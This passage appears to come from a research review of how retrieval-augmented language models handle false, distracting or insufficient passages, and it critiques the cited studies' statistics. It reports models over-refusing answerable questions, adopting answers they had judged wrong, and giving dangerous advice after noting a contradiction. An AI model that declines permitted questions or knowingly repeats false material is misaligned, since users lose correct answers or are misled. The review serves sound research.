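The automatic judge agreed poorly with people, scoring 0.12 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, across the 194 replies that both rated. It rated 41% of the replies dangerous, compared with 15% for people. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their work as a qualitative diagnosis.

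Besides inflating the rates, the judge's errors make real differences between groups of replies look smaller. The published figures imply that the judge flagged about 58% of the replies that people found dangerous and 38% of those that people found safe, so it shrinks any real difference between two groups to about a fifth of its size (58 − 38 = 20 points out of 100). If acknowledging a contradiction really lowered dangerous advice by 40 points, the judge would show a drop of about 8, and the independence test would count that as no relationship. Mistakes in counting acknowledgements shrink the difference further.

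Such mistakes are common. The word "however" accounted for 41–68% of the acknowledgements, depending on the model, and people use it for many other purposes. When it is not counted, Qwen2.5-7B no longer acknowledges contradictions more often than the 1.5B model. The user also tells the model at turn 2 that the sources seem contradictory, so a model can acknowledge this by repeating the user's words, whether or not it detected anything in the documents.

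The study also doesn't isolate steering. All six schedules include misleading sentences at some point, so we can't tell how much of the advice would have been dangerous without them. When the conversation accumulated but the documents did not, Qwen2.5-7B's danger rate at turn 2 was already 87%, compared with 94% when both accumulated. The local models' replies also stopped after 120 tokens, which may have cut off warnings at the end.

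The trend with model size is also questionable, because Yu and colleagues used a different judge for the largest model. That judge wrongly flags 50% of safe replies, compared with 38% for the judge used on the smaller models. Human raters found dangerous advice in 18%, 15%, 22% and 24% of replies, from the smallest model to the largest, which is weak evidence of a trend with only 25 replies per size.

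Human labels are consistent with the main claim. In 50 conversations per model, the danger rates with and without an acknowledgement differed by at most 2.2 points. However, only 4 to 14 of each model's 50 conversations contained an acknowledgement, so the true differences could be much larger. Some of the published human figures also can't be right. Mistral-7B's danger rate in conversations with an acknowledgement is given as 6.3%, which is impossible with only 4 such conversations. For the largest Qwen, one table reports 10 dangerous replies in conversations with an acknowledgement and an overall danger rate of 24%, which would be 6 out of 25. Qwen2.5-7B's danger rate after an acknowledgement is 13.6% in one table and 7 out of 13 in another.

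The human labels support the claim that models sometimes acknowledge a contradiction and then give dangerous advice anyway, but they don't establish how often. They match the judge's finding that permission to express uncertainty helped Qwen2.5-7B (from 15% to 8% dangerous) and didn't help Llama-3-8B (from 11% to 13%), but with 25 replies per condition these are differences of a reply or two. They contradict the judge on Mistral-7B, where asking for contradictions first left the danger rate about the same (6% and 5%). The contrast between Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B is also doubtful. People rated Qwen's advice as dangerous more often in the table above, but Mistral's slightly more often in the sample of 194 replies (18% against 15%).

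Yu and colleagues also argue that the model represents the danger internally but fails to use it. The evidence is weak. From Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states at turn 2, their best probe predicted dangerous advice at turn 3 with 64.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probe did best at the first layer, before the model has done much processing of the text. It may have picked up only which of the six scenarios the conversation was about.

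### Grading a passage and then answering with it

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models a question with a false passage and recorded the closed-book answer, the answer with the passage in the prompt, and a separate verdict on whether the passage's answer was correct. They also tried using the verdict to choose the final answer, taking the passage's answer if the model judged the passage correct and the closed-book answer if not.

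The experiment was meant to find a remedy, but its results also give a minimum size for the gap between judging a passage and acting on that judgement. When the passage is false, using the model's verdict on it to choose the answer works only if the model judged the passage false and also knew the right answer. (This ignores the occasional false passage that yields a correct answer.) With GPT-4o, this method was right on 71.3% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA. With the passage in the prompt, GPT-4o answered only 23.3% correctly. So on at least 48.0% of the questions (71.3 − 23.3), GPT-4o could recognise the passage as false and knew the right answer, but still gave a wrong one. That is at least two thirds of the questions on which it could recognise the false passage and knew the answer.

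The same subtraction works for the other question sets.

| Question set | Right closed-book | Right with false passage in prompt | Judged passage false and knew the answer | Of those, answered wrongly with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.7% | 23.3% | 71.3% | at least 67% |
| PopQA | 81.0% | 12.3% | 73.3% | at least 83% |
| RedditQA | 84.1% | 12.5% | 66.5% | at least 81% |
| NaturalQA | 66.7% | 12.7% | 51.3% | at least 75% |
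| FreshQA | 63.3% | 5.7% | 44.0% | at least 87% |
| ClashEval | 39.0% | 24.7% | 23.0% | no minimum |

The last column is a very high conditional switch rate. RedditQA matters most here because its false passages are real Reddit posts, while the other sets mostly use text that a language model altered or wrote. On ClashEval, GPT-4o did slightly better with the passage in the prompt than by following its own verdict, so the subtraction is inconclusive there.

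Part of the effect comes from the prompt, which included an instruction to use the document to help answer the question and three worked examples in which the document was right. The model may therefore have given some of its wrong answers just because it was following the instruction.

Huang and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned that the document might not be trustworthy and put the question before the document. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini then answered 48.0% correctly with a false passage, up from 12.3%. Following its own verdict would have given 47.4%, so the minimum gap disappears, though a real gap may remain because the model could be right on different questions each time. Llama-3-8B rose only from 12.0% to 23.3%, while following its own verdict would have given 42.0%. Even after an explicit warning, the smaller model therefore still recognised the false passage without giving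 the right answer on at least 19% of the questions. The order of question and document also seems to matter a lot. In a pilot test on TriviaQA, putting the question first raised accuracy with false passages from 33.3% to 48%.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found even higher rates with proposed answers instead of passages. They tested twelve models in more than ten million trials. Separate trials measured whether a model could solve a problem unaided, whether it could judge a proposed answer, and whether it adopted that answer when a tool or a user supplied it. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the right answer is 127.

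Checking an answer to a logic problem means testing whether a set of true/false values satisfies every condition. On these problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. One model rejected every wrong answer during checking and then adopted all of them. On scientific problems the rate reached 99.4%. Models can often check answers that they couldn't have found themselves, so some may have adopted a bad answer because they had no better one. That explanation wouldn't apply to Huang and colleagues' questions, which the model could already answer.

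Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a proposed answer with a simple formula. If *v* is the proposed answer and *y* an alternative, then

log odds of *v* over *y* afterwards = *w* × (log odds beforehand) + push from the evidence

A model that follows Bayes' rule has *w* = 1, so its earlier confidence counts in full. On arithmetic problems, every model measured had a *w* between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model favours its own answer by 99 to 1, and the evidence multiplies the odds of the other answer by 36, as in the earlier example. With *w* = 1, the model should keep its answer, now by about 3 to 1. With *w* = 0.4, the original 99 to 1 counts as only about 6 to 1, so the model switches even though it was sure of its answer and the evidence was too weak to justify the change.

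*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) starts with errors in fact-checking and examines how many the model could have recognised. Models had to label claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. The prompt described the "conflicting" label in detail, gave three examples, and forbade models to pick a side when the evidence was mixed. On 150 claims that the dataset marks as conflicting, four models still picked a side 21–48% of the time. One such claim is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence includes a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three models answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

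Xu then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of the models said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side, and for fewer than 12% of the claims on which picking a side was right. (The other two models failed the validity checks that Xu had set for this test in advance.)

The two-thirds figure is a share of the model's errors, whereas a switch rate is a share of the conflicts it recognised. Suppose a model wrongly picks a side on 45 of 150 claims and, when asked again, sees the conflict in 30 of them. If it also sees the conflict in 95 of the 105 claims it labelled correctly, it ignored 30 of 125 recognised conflicts, or 24%. The model would then usually act on the conflicts it recognised, even though it could recognise the conflict in most of its errors. Xu also cautions that nobody has independently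 validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable answers.

None of these three experiments used passages that a model had graded as irrelevant. The 20.3% from *MisleadQA* appears to be the only published rate for distracting passages, and there doesn't seem to be one for random passages. The *MisleadQA* rate is much lower than Huang and colleagues' minimums, which isn't surprising, because their passages were false and came with an instruction to use them.

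### Making the model compare before it answers

If models can make a judgement when asked but fail to use it, having them make it first might help. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) test this in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* with a prompt they call Context-Driven Decomposition. The model states the answer the passage implies, states the answer from its own knowledge, compares the two, identifies the claim that causes any conflict, and only then decides. The passage is already in the prompt when the model answers from its own knowledge, so that answer isn't truly closed-book.

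They tried the prompt on 2,250 questions with passages that Gemini 2.5 Flash had altered, for example by swapping a name or introducing a contradiction. Gemini's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. The three Claude models improved less, with Haiku rising from 79.0% to 81.2%, Sonnet from 76.0% to 80.6% and Opus from 79.4% to 82.0%.

These altered passages were often still useful. Gemini answered 44.7% of the questions correctly with no passage, and the "misleading" passages improved its accuracy by 18 points on average, even with the ordinary prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that many alterations changed one claim but left other evidence for the answer in place. On unaltered passages, the new prompt lowered Gemini's accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, which cancelled out its benefit in a test with equal numbers of altered and unaltered passages.

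Chen and colleagues used more clearly false passages in a test of 500 questions about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Each passage stated the misconception. Gemini answered 15.0% of the questions correctly with the ordinary prompt and 62.0% with the decomposition. Chen and colleagues didn't test these questions without a passage, so we don't know how many answers the passages changed from correct to wrong.

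To test whether the written comparison affected the answer, Chen and colleagues inserted a false statement into it that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context completely, then had the model finish. Gemini's accuracy on the altered passages fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, a relative drop of 64%. The Claude models' accuracy hardly changed, ranging from a relative drop of 7% to a relative gain of 3%.

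The prompt improved accuracy in all four models, but only Gemini's answers clearly depended on the written comparison. Much of the benefit may come from the instruction to check for conflicts, which can affect how a model reads the passage before it writes anything. A one-sentence instruction to use the passage but override it when it conflicts with established facts raised Gemini's accuracy to 73.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from the full prompt. The Claude models may also have read the inserted line, recognised that it was wrong, and reached the right answer anyway. In that case, their reasoning still mattered, but the test failed to disrupt it.

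Gemini's drop is also ambiguous, because the inserted line is partly an instruction. A model that follows "trust the context completely" will answer from a false passage whether or not its earlier comparison had any influence. Chen and colleagues also cut the comparison off after its second step, and Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.6%, below its score with no passage. The cut therefore probably disrupted the required output format as well as the reasoning.

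The content of the steps matters, at least for Gemini. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with five empty steps, such as restating the question, accuracy fell to 40.1%, so extra writing alone can't explain the improvement.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separates how much a correct judgement helps from whether the model can make one. Its benchmark has 458 queries with real search results, and experts labelled whether and how the results disagree. A good response should put the newest figure first when some sources are out of date, and present both sides when sources express different opinions.

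Models identified the type of disagreement correctly 53–65% of the time. Having them do this before answering raised the share of suitable responses by 9 points on average, and giving them the experts' label raised it by 24. With the experts' label, all the models responded suitably 88–91% of the time. On this task, then, models mostly act on a correct judgement when the prompt contains one, and much of the remaining problem is that their own judgements are wrong. But "suitable" mostly describes how a response treats disagreement, so these results don't show whether a model can resist a false passage that it has identified.

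### Whether a model can say what moved its answer

Several of these experiments rely on models' statements about passages. Naphade (2026) tested one kind of statement directly in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*. The test used GroupQA, which contains 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web documents for each.

For each of 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would have the most impact if removed. He then removed each document in turn and measured how much the model's probability of answering yes changed. The model had named the document with the largest effect for 26% of the questions, compared with about 11% expected from picking at random.

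The test is harder to pass than it looks, because if two documents make the same argument, removing either one may change nothing, even if together they decided the answer. By Naphade's measure, adding all the documents changed this model's probability of answering yes by less than one percentage point on average. With so small an overall effect, tiny differences that no explanation could be expected to capture may determine which document counts as "most influential".

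Naphade also reports that reasoning step by step changed the probability of "yes" by less than half a point on average, and concludes that the reasoning mainly justifies an answer already reached. The prompt encourages this by placing the request for reasoning after the model's first answer. Models that reason before answering could behave differently.

In the same experiments, models did much better at describing the documents. In 89.8% of cases they noticed that the documents conflicted, and in 76.2% they correctly said which side each document supported. Anyone can check these answers by reading the documents, but identifying which document changed the answer requires knowledge of the model's own processing, which the model may not be able to access reliably.

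GroupQA gives little reason to doubt the verdicts in Huang and colleagues' or Xu's experiments, where the model judged the evidence in a separate request and the researchers compared its judgement with a known label. It gives more reason to doubt reservations a model expresses while explaining its answer, such as those in the reasoning traces that Zheng and colleagues read. Kawada and Kellis found that when they changed a model's answer by intervening inside the model, its later verdict on the proposed answer could change to match, so a verdict given after an answer may result from that answer.

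## Tests in which the model may decline to answer

If a prompt tells a model to decline when the passages don't support an answer, the model has to notice that the support is missing and then act on it. Abstention therefore sits between recognition and action. For passages that don't support an answer,

P(answers) = P(misses the problem) × P(answers | misses it) + P(notices it) × P(answers | notices it)

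The recognition–steering gap can appear only when a model notices that the passages are useless and answers anyway. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions whose passages are useless. It may have missed the problem in those 40 and declined the other 60 because it noticed, or it may have noticed the problem in all 100 and still answered 40. Most abstention tests can't distinguish these cases because they don't ask the model to judge the passages separately. A model that notices the problem may also ignore the instruction and give its closed-book answer, in which case the passage hasn't steered it.

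Declining to answer doesn't prove that a model has recognised a passage as irrelevant. A model that declines every question will also decline those with irrelevant passages, so these tests also need questions that the passages do answer.

### A score for how distracting a passage is

The distracting-effect score of Amiraz and colleagues measures how likely a model is not to abstain. For a question *q* and an unhelpful passage *p*, it is

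DE = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

The prompt tells the model to reply NO-RESPONSE if it declines to answer, and not to use its own knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues fill in NO-RESPONSE as the answer, run the model once over the whole text, and record the probability of that answer's first token.

Suppose a model is asked when Abraham Lincoln was born and is given the sentence about his eldest son's birth in August 1843. Only three first tokens have a significant probability: the start of NO-RESPONSE, with a logit of 4, "August", with 3, and "February", with 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 77.4. The probability of declining is 54.6 ÷ 77.4 = 0.71, so DE is 0.29. About 0.26 of this is the probability of "August". The rest is the probability of "February", which is also counted as distraction even though it starts the correct answer.

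Amiraz and colleagues computed the score with seven Llama, Qwen and Falcon models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Passages ranked in much the same order across the models, and the researchers concluded that how distracting a passage is depends mostly on the passage itself. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with pseudo-words, by contrast, the affected questions had nothing in common from one model to the next. Models seem to share a vulnerability to misleading content but not to noise.

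Models that rank passages similarly can still differ widely in how they score a single passage. A passage tracing "Roses are red" to medieval French poetry scored 0.09 with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.98 with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. In contrast, when the question was when *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), a passage about a later run starting in September 2007 scored 1.00 with all seven models. Falcon-3-3B gave most passages very high scores because it often ignored the instruction to decline, so its scores are weak evidence about the passages.

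Better search can make the unhelpful passages it returns more misleading. Unhelpful passages near the top of the search results had higher scores than those further down, and adding a reranker raised the average score of those in the top five positions. Jin and colleagues had reported in 2024 that irrelevant results from stronger search components also mislead models more. This is probably because a good search component selects passages that look like answers, and these are also more likely to mislead the language model. These results cover only the unhelpful passages, though. A reranker also moves gold passages up, so it can still improve the system as a whole.

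To check that the score predicts harm, Amiraz and colleagues placed one unhelpful passage, or distractor, beside a gold passage and asked for a concise answer, with no option to decline. They called a distractor weak if its score was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the gold passage alone and how many percentage points each kind of distractor lowered it, averaged over both orders of the two passages.

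| Model | Correct with gold only | Points lost to a hard distractor | Points lost to a weak distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 11.4 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 10.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 5.9 | 1.0 |

Hard distractors lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 11 points, even though the correct answer was in the prompt. The weak distractors are more relevant to the gap between recognising an irrelevant passage and ignoring it. The model would decline to answer with a probability above 80% when shown only a weak distractor, so it mostly recognises that the passage has no answer. Weak distractors still lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Some or all of that drop may come from adding any text, since the experiment had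 no neutral passage for comparison.

Amiraz and colleagues also used the score to choose training data. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. Half the examples contained one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half contained only distracting ones. This training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 2 to 8 points on four question sets, compared with training on ordinary search results. The 8-billion-parameter model gained about 2.5 points on three sets and lost slightly on the fourth.

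Most of the benefit came on questions for which no passage contained the answer. On TriviaQA, the larger model got 39.8% of these right before training, 58.4% after training on reranked search results, and 68.9% after training on the hard distractors. The training target was always the correct answer and never a refusal, so the models learned to fall back on memory rather than decline. Part of the improvement may have come from the models giving an answer instead of remarking that the passages were no help.

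### Enough information, but wrong

A model told to decline if the passages lack the information has to check whether they are sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if the information in it supports some plausible answer to the question. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The supported answer doesn't have to be true, so a false passage can be sufficient.

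*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tests three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, without further training, on the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the "missing" condition, all five passages came from the top of the search results and none contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, one was a gold passage with the correct answer replaced with a wrong one. For example, the singer Tami Lynn became Anne Archer.

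When told to abstain if the context lacked enough information, the models answered at most 1% of the questions in the missing condition. In the misleading condition they answered 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and question set, with an average of 41.6%. Asking them to reason first about whether the context was sufficient lowered the average only to 37.8%.

The first result is evidence against a large gap for distracting passages, because these small models evidently recognised that the answer was missing and abstained nearly every time. The test made abstaining easier by requiring the models to fill in a field marked "answer" or "abstain", so the decision was explicit. It also helped that the models knew few of the answers, with a closed-book accuracy of only 12%.

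The second result is mostly a failure of recognition. The passage contained enough information, and a model that can't name the singer without it has little basis for rejecting the name it gives. The same caution applies to the earlier finding that only 4.3% of the 2,350 answers to misleading questions were correct. That figure combines results from five ways of handling abstention, and it would have been low even if the models had given every correct answer they could give without the context. The prompts also instructed the models to use only the context.

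The models declined much more often on HotpotQA, where a question requires several linked facts, than on Natural Questions, where one fact is usually enough. The paper suggests that a swapped name breaks the chain of facts, which reveals the swap. Some swaps were also crude, such as one that changed Indonesia's opponent from the Dutch Empire to Samuel Adams Brewery. But the main result still held without the swaps that a manual check had marked as broken.

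### Declining for the wrong reason

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also identify what is wrong. They used language models to introduce defects into answerable questions and their passages. For example, a question about when the East India Company took control of India was changed to refer only to "the company", and its passage now also mentions the Dutch East India Company. The tested model must either answer or choose one of six reasons for refusing, such as ambiguity or contradiction. It should still answer if the defect is mild enough for a careful reader to resolve.

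Claude 4 Sonnet did best on single-document questions, refusing with the right reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal. On multi-document questions it did so in 36.1% of such cases, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, in 47.4%. The failures include refusals with the wrong reason as well as answers. The averages across models separate these two errors.

| Defect | Single document: answers anyway | Single document: right reason | Multiple documents: answers anyway | Multiple documents: right reason |
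|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | 82.7% | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| Missing information | 11.5% | 88.1% | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 53.2% | 11.9% | 53.3% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 7.6% | 52.8% | 2.7% |
| Question asks for opinion or prediction | 9.5% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 26.1% |

If we weight each defect by its number of cases, the models answered about 14% of the single-document questions that they should have refused and 35% of the multi-document ones. They refused another third of the single-document questions and just over a quarter of the multi-document ones, but for the wrong reason. When a single document had the wrong level of detail, for example, they usually declined and said that information was missing. A user would hardly mind this error. It is also the reverse of the gap between recognising an irrelevant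 passage and ignoring it, since here the model acts correctly despite misidentifying the problem.

Models did worse with several documents, answering an average of 56.9% of questions with missing information, compared with 11.5% when there was one document. They may have overlooked the defect among the other passages, or noticed it and answered from something else. Muhamed and colleagues describe a case in which passages about a "charging foul" in sport drew a model away from the relevant ones about credit charges. That looks like poor detection, but without a separate verdict on each case we can't say how common it is. A human check also rejected 11.7% of a sample of the multi-document cases, so the benchmark itself caused some of the errors.

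Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens improved its refusals by less than a point. Muhamed and colleagues argue that training is more promising, citing OLMo models trained on comparisons of better and worse responses. The evidence is thin, because the average gain in refusal accuracy across four model sizes was 2.8 points, almost all of it from one size. The models in *RefusalBench* date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

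### When the passages contain no answer

Not every system matches the small models' near-perfect abstention when evidence is missing. In *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025) split long lists of Wikipedia pages into "windows" of up to a few dozen pages and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro one at a time. The model had to answer from the current window or reply that the answer wasn't there, in which case it received the next one. When a window had no relevant page, the model still gave an answer 54.3% of the time. Giving it up to eight worked examples, half of them showing a correct refusal, made no significant difference.

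These errors accumulate across windows. If a model wrongly answers 54.3% of useless windows, independently, it declines to answer on all of three such windows only 0.457³ ≈ 10% of the time. Accuracy did fall considerably when the model started from the bottom of the search results and so read more useless windows before the relevant one.

However, 54.3% probably overstates how often the model made something up. A window counted as useless if it lacked the pages that the dataset marks as relevant. On TriviaQA, the top 50 search results included a marked page for 66% of the questions, but the model answered 82.9% correctly when given those 50 pages. It must therefore have correctly answered at least about half of the 34% of questions that had no marked page. Those answers came either from unmarked pages that contained the answer or from memory. The test appears to count any answer to a window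 without a marked page as false, even if the answer is correct.

Joren and colleagues met the same complication. Models in their experiments answered correctly in 35–62% of cases with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes/no questions. In others, the passages contained one fact and the model supplied the rest from what it had learned in training. One question, for example, asks which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passages list the film's cast but not the television roles. Most users want a correct answer in such a case, and the ideal that Joren and colleagues set allows the model to combine the passages with its own knowledge to give one.

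Even so, their study contains some of the better evidence for the gap. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, correctly judged whether the context was sufficient in 93% of 115 test cases. When the model was asked to answer questions, adding passages lowered its abstention rate from 100% to 18.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of that drop is desirable, because many of the passages did contain the answer.

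Joren and colleagues then used Gemini's judgements to sort the questions by whether the context was sufficient. Gemini's own results on insufficient context therefore test whether it acts on those judgements, and it often gave a wrong answer when it could have declined. It had declined every question when given no passages, so adding passages replaced refusals with wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show that Gemini knew the right answers, though, and Gemini judged the context in separate requests from those in which it answered. It probably knew some of the answers it declined to give without passages, which suggests that the prompt also strongly affected its willingness to answer.

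### Why confidence is a poor warning

If a model became less certain whenever a passage misled it, a developer could have it decline to answer when its certainty dropped. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, looked for such a drop in three models. They sampled 15 answers per question and selected the questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly wrongly with a false one. The models were no more uncertain when they answered wrongly. If anything, uncertainty scores were lower for the wrong answers than for the correct answers given without the passage.

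Their main score takes the *K* tokens with the highest logits at each step and treats the logits *a* as amounts of evidence:

uncertainty = *K* ÷ Σ(*a* + 1)

The score falls when the logits are high overall, even if the top two tokens are about equally likely. With *K* = 2, logits of 20 and 10 give 2 ÷ 32 = 0.063, although the first token is almost certain. Two logits of 20 make the tokens equally likely, yet the score is lower, at 2 ÷ 42 = 0.048. Zhou and colleagues also averaged the score over only the most certain tokens in each answer. The result therefore shows that this score fails to flag false passages, but it is weaker evidence that the models were confident in their answers.

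A more general reason to expect the failure is that a passage stating an answer makes the next words easy to predict, whether or not the answer is true. Token-level certainty reflects what the model is likely to write given the prompt, so a clear but false passage can raise it. Zhou and colleagues predicted errors better with probes on hidden states, but they tested the probes on questions without passages.

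*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* concludes that misleading passages make models sure of wrong answers. Its evidence is the gap between models' stated confidence and how often they behave correctly, which was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for misleading passages. But correct abstentions also widen this gap, because they count as correct behaviour and models report low confidence when they abstain. The gap was 0.69 in the missing condition, where the same instruction led to almost perfect abstention, so a large gap can't show that models are overconfident in wrong answers.

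*RefusalBench* offers more direct evidence. The models it tested gave more than 73% of their responses with maximum confidence, but only 40–69% of the responses were correct. Their confidence was somewhat more accurate for refusals than for answers.

### The cost of declining too often

The opposite error is over-refusal, or declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. On the *RefusalBench* questions that called for an answer, models declined 34% on average with a single document and 46% with several. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the single-document refusals it should have made, but it also declined more than 60% of the answerable questions, so the first figure alone would overstate its ability to recognise defects. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to decline more answerable questions (correlation −0.78). The answerable questions contained mild defects, so some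 caution was understandable. The strict instruction in *MisleadQA* produced the same trade-off, replacing many correct answers with abstentions.

Comparing the answer with the model's memory can catch false passages, but it also rejects many correct answers. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tested a check that declines whenever the answer from the passages disagrees with a confident closed-book answer. The share of misleading questions that models answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%. However, the models also declined 49.8% of the questions they had answered correctly from gold passages, because their memory was often wrong where the passage was right.

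A second check used a separate classifier to test whether any passage contradicted the closed-book answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, the check discarded 30.5% of the correct answers from gold passages. Replacing the closed-book answer with the true one cut this loss to 1.1% and left the protection against false passages about the same. Deployed systems don't have the true answer, but the test shows that the model's unreliable memory caused most of the loss.

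Joren and colleagues decide when a model should decline by combining a label for whether the context is sufficient with the model's own estimate that its answer is right. They don't rely on the label alone because models sometimes answer correctly when the context is insufficient, and always declining would lose those answers. A simple statistical model turns the label and the estimate into a risk score, and the builder chooses how much risk to accept. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, although on one question set the label did not improve Gemma's results. Fine-tuning models on examples with "I don't know" as the target worked less well, and the models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

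The right threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, the model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% when the harm equals the good, and 95% when the harm is 19 times as great, as it might be for a question about a drug dose.

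## Evidence from reading internal states

When researchers ask a model to judge a passage in one request and to answer a question with it in another, they can't tell whether the model made the same judgement while answering. They can instead record its hidden states just before it answers, with the passages in the prompt, and check whether those states differ between helpful and unhelpful passages. If they do, the model has encoded some difference between the passages, though that difference may not affect its answer.

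### How researchers train and test a probe

Researchers start with prompts whose correct label they know, such as "the passages contain the answer" or "they do not". They run the language model on each prompt and save the hidden state at the last token, the position from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They then fit a simple formula to these vectors. With two labels and a hidden state *h*, the usual choice is

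P(passages contain the answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The researchers repeat this for every layer, pick the layer that does best on a validation set, and report its accuracy on questions that they used for neither step.

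A probe this simple can compute little by itself, so high accuracy suggests that the language model had already computed the distinction. But the probe will pick up any difference between the examples under each label, including prompt length. Researchers therefore need examples that differ only in the property they are studying, or a comparison with a good classifier that uses only the text.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions paired with paragraphs that often lacked the answer. With an ordinary prompt, the models usually answered anyway. Flan-T5's F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 37.3 out of 100 on one question set and 5.7 on another. Yet a probe trained on internal states from 800 examples could separate answerable from unanswerable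 questions, and probes trained on one question set also worked on others.

Flan-T5's two scores rose to 91.5 and 85.6 when the prompt specified a reply for unanswerable questions. The model could evidently act on what the probe detected, but the ordinary prompt had no instruction to do so. A gap between a probe's results and a model's answers can therefore come from the prompt.

### Answerable, insufficient and conflicting documents

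Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison of probes and prompts in *Knowing Before Answering*. They took 2,391 questions from three standard question sets and made three five-passage prompts for each. The answerable version has one gold passage and four others found by keyword search. The insufficient version has five passages without the answer. The conflicting version has the gold passage, a copy with a different answer, and three other passages. Huq and colleagues also replaced the real answers with made-up ones throughout, so that models couldn't answer from memory.

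The probe had to identify the version from one layer's activations. The models had to show the same judgement in their replies, by answering, declining or reporting a conflict. The table gives the accuracy of the probe and of the best of four prompting methods for ten of the sixteen models. Guessing would score 0.33.

| Model | Best prompt | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1-Tiny-90M | 0.35 | 0.69 |
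| OLMo-2-1B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Across all sixteen models, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91. Two classifiers given only the text did little better than chance. One used word frequencies and scored 0.356. The other, a ready-made model for judging whether one text supports or contradicts another, scored 0.369.

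The probe's advantage varies by model. When prompted, gpt-oss-20b did as well as its probe, and Qwen3-4B came fairly close. On the versions of the questions with insufficient documents, gpt-oss-20b correctly declined 94% of the time and OLMo-3.1-32B 97%, averaged over the four prompts. Their probes were right in 93% of these cases, so these two models declined about as often as a probe could detect the problem.

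OLMo-3.1-32B handled only 41% of the answerable cases and 44% of the conflicting ones correctly, while its probe was correct on 86% and 90%. Huq and colleagues attribute this pattern to over-refusal, which also makes the 97% less impressive.

### Why most of the prompted scores are so low

Ten of the sixteen models scored 0.36 or less even with the best prompt. A model that always answers scores 0.33, because a third of the cases are answerable. Huq and colleagues report that the smaller models and those without instruction tuning always answered. They list five of the sixteen as base models, which have not been trained to follow an instruction to decline, so their low scores are weak evidence of whether a model ignores something it has recognised.

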